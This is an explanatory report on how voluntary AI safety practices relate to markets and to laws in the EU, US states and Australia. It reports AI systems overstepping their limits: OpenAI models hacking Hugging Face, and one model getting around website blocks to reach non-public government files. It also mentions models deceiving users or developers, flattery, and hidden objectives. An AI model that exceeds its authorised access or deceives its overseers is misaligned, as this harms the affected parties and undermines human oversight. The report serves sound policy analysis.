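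A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, finding "ample support" for the department's conclusion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also objects that the secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

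In August, a federal judge in San Francisco had ruled the opposite way on a parallel designation under a different law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judge found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals court's decision still stood in mid-November.

Anthropic's limits were about what customers may do with Claude, so the dispute isn't direct evidence about how buyers treat alignment practices. It shows that a developer can lose a very large customer by going beyond the law. Other developers may conclude that it's safer to promise less. Anthropic went to court, and there is no sign that the penalty made it give up the limits.

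The government's argument also raises a problem for alignment certificates. Such a certificate would show buyers that a model pursues the goals its developer intends, but the Pentagon worried that Anthropic's intentions might differ from its own. The Pentagon would presumably still value evidence that a model doesn't deceive its operators or exceed its orders. To appeal to such a buyer, a certificate would also need to show that the developer couldn't change the model without the customer knowing.

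### Employees and the resignations of 2026

Employees can see things that customers can't, such as whether a manager skipped a deception test to meet a deadline. They are also expensive to replace, so a company that loses recruits over a rival's safety practice has a reason to consider adopting it, and Amodei says this happens.

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left that company. He called its culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowing down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026).

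Coxon left Anthropic, the developer with the highest grade on the AI Safety Index, so these departures don't simply show staff leaving careless companies for careful ones. One possible reason is that Anthropic attracts people who worry about catastrophic risk, and they are the most likely to resign over it. Two resignations also can't show how safety affects hiring in general. Records of which job offers researchers turned down, and why, would be much better evidence.

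It's also unclear whether the resignations changed anything. OpenAI had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra by the time Robinson's departure became public. Anthropic postponed its training run two months after Coxon left, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. But Coxon's warning drew a lot of public attention to AI risk, so it may have had some influence through politics.

In October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, 2026). If many did, the companies would find it harder to recruit, which could push them towards safety, but they would also lose the people most likely to run alignment tests and object when a manager ignored the results.

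A certificate would probably matter more to applicants than to current staff, who can already see how their employer behaves. Suppose a developer employs 500 researchers at an average of $1 million a year, and a credible certificate makes them willing to accept 3 per cent less. The developer would save $15 million a year, enough to fund a substantial alignment practice. The 3 per cent is a guess, but the calculation shows how a few hundred researchers could reward a developer more than millions of consumers who rarely pay extra.

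### Whether paying for reliability also pays for alignment

A customer has good reason to pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, but much less reason to pay for a lower risk of catastrophe. If a bank loses $2 million a year to errors by its AI agents, a model that halved those losses would be worth $1 million a year to the bank, which would get that benefit only by buying the model.

In the earlier insurance example, alignment work was worth $500 million a year to the world because it halved the risk of a catastrophe. If the bank would suffer one ten-thousandth of the harm, its share of that benefit is $50,000 a year. But the bank gets this benefit even if it buys a cheaper model from another developer, as long as other customers pay for the work. If it is one of 1,000 similar customers, its own contribution funds about a thousandth of the work and buys it about $50 of protection a year.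 Even if all 1,000 customers paid the full $50,000, they would raise only $50 million a year, a tenth of what the work is worth.

The best reply is that reliability and alignment often require the same work. A developer that stops an agent from deceiving its paying users also makes the agent safer for everyone else. OpenAI had both reliability and alignment reasons to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* reaches a similar theoretical conclusion about failures that cost customers money.

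The overlap is weaker where customers like the misbehaviour. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that flattery raises users' satisfaction with an AI system but makes its answers less reliable. A developer that trained its model to be more honest could therefore lose customers. The experiment on warning labels suggests that telling people about the flattery would do little to change this.

Customers can also get the reliability they want without any change to the model's aims, because the company selling an agent can restrict its tools. The model may still tend to exceed its instructions wherever nothing blocks it. Customers have no reason to pay for even a partial fix to a hidden objective that never appears in ordinary use.

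Commercial demand is therefore most likely to support testing for unauthorised actions and monitoring agents as they work. It supports research on hidden objectives less, and it can work against rules for delaying a release. The users who threatened to leave OpenAI over GPT-6.1 Astra were among those the model was most likely to deceive.

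## The legal record: which voluntary AI safety practices became binding

A law can require a safety practice even when customers won't pay for it. Since 2025, the European Union and three American states have required frontier developers to follow practices much like those some of them had already adopted, and Australia plans to do the same. Several of these laws require less than the most careful companies were already doing, and lawmakers may have had reasons to act other than the companies' example.

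| Law | Dates | Who has the main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model above 10²⁶ operations | $1 million per violation |
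| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | In force from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Australia's proposal | Announced in November 2026, with no date for a bill | Developers of the most advanced models | Not yet set |

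("Operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model, a rough measure of the model's scale.)

### Six practices and what the law made of them

Companies had tried most of these practices before any of the laws took effect, but the legal version is sometimes weaker and sometimes stronger than the voluntary one.

| Practice | Early voluntary example | Where it is or will be law | How the law compares |
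|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | California, New York, Illinois | Common practice: a company must have one but largely chooses what it promises |
| Testing before release | OpenAI's outside testers for GPT-4, early 2023 | EU, and in part the three states | The EU requires tests. The states require risk assessments but leave the tests and pass marks to the company |
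| Reporting incidents | Disclosures when a company chose to make them | EU and all three states | More than common practice, but the states cover few kinds of incident |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Anthropic's and G42's frameworks, by 2025 | California, Illinois | More than most companies promised, mainly for staff who handle safety risks |
| Outside audit | G42's framework, early 2025 | Illinois | More regular than most outside checks, but limited to compliance |
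| Assessing loss of control | Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, 2026 | EU, and in part the three states | The EU asks for more than most frameworks contained. The states ask for less than the leaders do |

Safety frameworks are the clearest case of a voluntary practice becoming law. Anthropic published the first one, governments at the Seoul summit asked other companies to do the same, and California then made publishing one compulsory. By contrast, legislators had little to copy for incident reporting, because companies had no common rule about when to tell a government that a model had caused harm.

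### California's duty to follow one's own framework

CIO Dive reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, about a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The new law draws on a report by a state expert group, according to the law firm DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Singer and colleagues describe the approach as "trust but verify". Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and the government gets some power to check.

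The best-known American developers, including Meta and xAI, had already published frameworks by then, so SB 53 probably didn't make any of them write one. It mainly reduced their freedom to ignore or quietly change what they had written. A large developer can now be fined for breaking its own framework, and it must publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. When xAI dropped its capability thresholds in August 2025, it gave no reason, but SB 53 would have required it to publish one.

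But the law doesn't require the framework to be any good. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal legislation, makes this its main criticism of the state laws. Suppose one developer promises to hold back any model that deceives testers in more than 1 per cent of trials, while another promises to "consider appropriate steps". If both release a model that deceives testers in 3 per cent of trials, only the first has broken the law.

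The fine is unlikely to worry either developer much, since a company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. An official finding that a developer broke a safety promise would probably hurt it more, and the second developer has avoided that risk too.

A company can also keep its ambitious promises out of the legal document. Anthropic did this openly in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), which introduced a separate framework for the law and left the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. When Anthropic dropped its pause pledge from the voluntary policy, SB 53 had been in force for eight weeks and probably made no difference. Keeping the two documents separate lets a company experiment with a demanding rule without risking a penalty, but the law may then not bind the company to its most important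 promises.

ARI would have a federal regulator set minimum standards for every framework, based partly on what developers have shown to be feasible. The regulator could tighten these standards but could not let safety margins fall below those of the previous cycle. This would make a leading developer's good practices binding on all developers more directly than any existing law does. But a developer might hesitate to demonstrate an expensive new test if it expected to have to keep running it. A developer that could run the test more cheaply than its rivals would have the opposite incentive.

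### New York's retreat and Illinois's audits

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill than the one that became law. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing with legislators to change it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

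The amended act, which Hochul signed in March 2026, closely follows California's law, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York therefore copied another state's law more than any company's practice. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* lists the reduced maximum penalties as $1 million and $3 million.

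New York's RAISE Act added a requirement that developers report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It also gave the state's financial regulator broad power to write rules. If the regulator used that power to specify what an adequate framework contains, New York could fix part of the weakness in California's approach without passing another law.

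Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the first state law to require yearly outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state senate passed it, gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

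The auditor has to assess the developer's internal controls and report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether that framework is strict enough, so the audit has much the same limitation as the certificates Responsible Care's members obtained.

Developers will also choose and pay their auditors. Illinois forbids developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the audit's result. These rules are sensible, but the act has nothing like the random assignment of auditors and the back-checks that improved pollution audits in Gujarat.

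One clause of the Illinois act could make a voluntary federal standard binding. The state may recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent to the act if it sets comparable requirements, including for incident reports and outside audits. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead. If it then fails to follow that document, it violates the Illinois act. The White House accord doesn't seem to qualify, since it sets no standard for reporting incidents, but future federal guidance might.

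The three states' laws probably affect developers across the country, because few companies would build a less careful version of a model for the other 47 states. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market, and DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls their laws a de facto national standard.

### How much alignment the state laws cover

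The Illinois text shares its main definitions with SB 53. It treats a model that evades its developer's or user's control as a source of catastrophic risk if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must describe how they manage risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

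The definition of a reportable incident comes closest to addressing alignment, because it includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The other kinds of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm.

Illinois's law is so narrow that it would probably not have required a report when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, unless the models had also deceived OpenAI in a way that met the definition. Nobody died, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* cites recent assessments that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events.

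The whistleblower protections have a related gap. Illinois's act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that colleagues had skipped a deception test might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

### Europe's voluntary code and the duties behind it

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act gives little detail on how to do this. The European Commission therefore had independent experts draft the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies may sign or decline. A company that signs can follow the code to show that it complies with the act. One that doesn't sign has the same duties but must convince the Commission that some other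 method is adequate.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Signing was voluntary, but the act's duties apply to Meta anyway, which makes the EU's law a clearer example of a binding minimum than SB 53.

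The code also goes further on alignment than the American laws. Signatories with the most capable models must always assess four risks, including loss of control. The code's description of that risk includes models that deceive people, seek power or resist changes to their goals. Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and give the Commission a report on the model before release. Each signatory still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the Commission's scrutiny.

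Signatories have to give their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office but don't always have to publish them in full. This may explain why the Future of Life Institute, whose grades were described earlier, was still urging Mistral to publish a full framework in 2026, even though Mistral had signed the code in 2025. If the code's safety chapter applies to Mistral's models, regulators may have seen a document that the graders could not see.

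Breaching the duties carried no real penalty until August 2026, when the Commission gained powers to inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). LawAI notes that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office and disclosed it publicly. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers pre-release testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the act will do much less about failures that happen before a model goes on sale.

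### When a voluntary safety claim breaks consumer law

A developer can face legal action for falsely claiming to follow a safety practice, even if no law requires that practice. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and concerns something that matters to their decisions.

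"We test every model for deception before release" is a factual claim that one skipped test would make false. "We take deception seriously" is much harder to disprove. Consumer law therefore shares SB 53's drawback of punishing broken promises but not the failure to make any. An investigator would also have to show that customers cared about the claim, which may be harder for claims about hidden objectives than for claims about privacy.

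The FTC has already used this power against TRUSTe, a certifier whose privacy seal attracted untrustworthy websites. In *TRUSTe Settles FTC Charges it Deceived Consumers Through Its Privacy Seal Program* (2014), the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had failed more than 1,000 times to conduct the annual client reviews it had promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 and accepted restrictions on its future claims. An AI certifier that skipped promised checks could face a similar case, so certifiers have some reason to be honest that doesn't depend on their clients.

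In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

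A subpoena is a request for evidence, so the inquiry doesn't establish that either company misled anyone. It does show that voluntary safety claims can have legal consequences. If the FTC finds a claim deceptive, it usually can't fine the company for a first offence under this law. Instead it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. This could make a voluntary promise binding on one company. But the inquiry also gives companies another reason to publish less.

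### Federal law that hasn't arrived

The federal government has mostly tried to limit state AI laws without replacing them. A budget bill would have banned enforcement of these laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. That December, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order didn't stop New York's governor from signing the RAISE Act eight days later or Illinois from passing its law the following summer.

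The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that members of the House introduced in July 2026, would do more than any of the state laws. According to Weil, the largest frontier developers would have to hire licensed IVOs, which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut chose a voluntary pilot, and Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

The White House accord of September 2026 also promises outside auditors, but they would report to a committee of the company's board. If Congress treated the accord as a substitute for the FRONTIER Act, the public would lose the Act's licensing of auditors and the auditors' reports to the government. VandeHei and Allen (2026) observe in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that 11 weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, in September, there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

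This looks like the preemption that economists have modelled, but the evidence that the accord delayed a law is weak. The administration opposed regulation long before the accord existed, so Congress probably wouldn't have passed a strict law that autumn even without it. In the preemption models, companies also point to their voluntary scheme as a reason not to legislate, but Amodei has written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

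The accord might lead to a law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding, and Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto any regulation, but Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

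Mandatory testing wouldn't necessarily be strict. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined one proposed federal framework that would require the government to evaluate each model before release. The evaluator couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. If the government had too few staff to finish evaluations on time, such a rule would mostly just delay releases.

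### Anthropic's draft bill

Companies can also weaken a law while asking for one. In June 2026 Anthropic called for mandatory independent tests and government power to block dangerous releases, as Quartz (2026) reported. A confidential draft bill that it had given to members of Congress leaked in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays its main terms:

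- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.
- Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as payment didn't depend on the results.
- The bill would override some state AI laws.

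Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, could forestall stricter laws, and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. The bill creates a power to block models, but ARI describes the administration as already preventing releases regularly, on criteria it hasn't specified. A statute with a short list of permitted grounds could therefore leave the government with less room to act than it has in practice.

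There is a reasonable case for narrower powers, since a government that can block any model for secret reasons can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. The word "imminent" is a bigger problem for alignment, because a model with a hidden objective might pose a serious risk for years before anyone could show that disaster was close.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put earlier proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company would like in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and answers that a company circulating a bill shows what it would accept. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise the text. The episode suggests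 that a company can sincerely want regulation and still propose a version that suits it.

### Amodei's plan of November 2026

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published five principles for legislation. He presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a start on each, so readers can compare what the company does on its own with what it thinks every company should have to do.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
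|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports every three to six months |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed bodies, with government power to block releases and training | Has outside experts review its risk reports in some circumstances |
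| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside each company with roughly the access of an employee | Has begun working with such evaluators |
| Limit on self-improvement | A wait, perhaps of 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model can help build its successors | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing | Limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Delayed one training run by at least six weeks |

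The waiting period is the most revealing row because both sides are numbers. Anthropic wants the law to require a wait at least four times as long as the one it has adopted itself, probably because waiting alone lets rivals gain ground, while a law would delay everyone. If so, the difference gives a rough idea of how much caution competition prevents, even at the developer with the best safety grades. It also suggests that companies would be unlikely to wait 60 days for a certificate unless it was valuable enough to make up for the lost time.

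David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that big developers can absorb the fixed costs but smaller ones can't, particularly those that build many small custom models. He is right that fixed costs weigh more on smaller companies. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.002 per cent for one with $50 billion.

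But 0.2 per cent is still not much, and the existing state laws exempt smaller companies from their most expensive duties. Anthropic's June proposal also had a cutoff, covering only companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. If a federal law kept a similar cutoff, Sacks's objection would apply mainly to the smaller frontier developers, not to startups. VandeHei and Allen reply that small models can be dangerous too, but this helps Sacks's case a little, because acting on it would mean extending the rules to startups.

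Other critics want regulation but don't want AI companies to design it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) rejects both Trump's opposition to regulation and leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Their concern is consistent with the models in which a leader supports rules that burden its rivals more than itself.

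That is probably not the whole explanation, however, because it would have given rivals reason to object. Instead, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours, and Hassabis and Elon Musk backed its direction. Agreeing with an essay is easy, so their positions on a specific bill will be better evidence.

### Whether incidents drove the laws

The dates of the earlier laws count against the explanation that governments acted because AI systems began to cause harm, and that voluntary practice had little to do with it. The EU published its code in July 2025 and California passed SB 53 that September, long before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Illinois's legislature sent its bill to the governor on 26 June 2026, also before the attack. Singer and colleagues describe several of the risks as hypothetical before SB 53 passed and documented only afterwards.

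Public concern can exist without an incident. A California Senate analysis of SB 53 lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sources, including Encode and the Secure AI Project (California Legislature). These groups might have pushed for a law even if no company had published a framework. That law would probably have been different, though, because SB 53 requires developers to describe thresholds, safeguards and release decisions much as their frameworks already did.

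Audits fit this pattern less well. Few developers had accepted anything like a yearly compliance audit when Illinois required one, and California's vetoed SB 1047 had already included outside checks. Legislators seem to have taken the idea more from that bill than from company practice.

Australia is the best case for the rival explanation. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model that was researching public spending on medicines got around website blocks and reached non-public files on a government Medicare statistics portal. The prime minister said that it obtained no personal details. On 10 November the government released a review of the incident and announced six duties for frontier developers on the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Companies would have to:

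1. keep their development and deployment secure
2. manage serious risks from their models
3. allow independent evaluations
4. report incidents quickly
5. publish safety and security frameworks
6. comply with standards that the government updates as the technology changes.

The incident very likely affected when Australia acted. But most of the duties resemble what developers already did or other governments already required, so earlier voluntary practice may have shaped what the government asked for. The important addition is the sixth duty, which would hold companies to a standard they didn't write and so make vague promises less useful to them. Australia hasn't yet introduced a bill or said what the standards would contain.

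The United States has had more incidents than Australia, its voters are unhappy about AI, and chief executives are asking for regulation, but it still has no federal law. Alarm evidently isn't enough when the president opposes legislation. Governments that were willing to act could write parts of existing frameworks into law fairly quickly. They had much less to copy for detecting hidden objectives, and the laws are weakest in that area.
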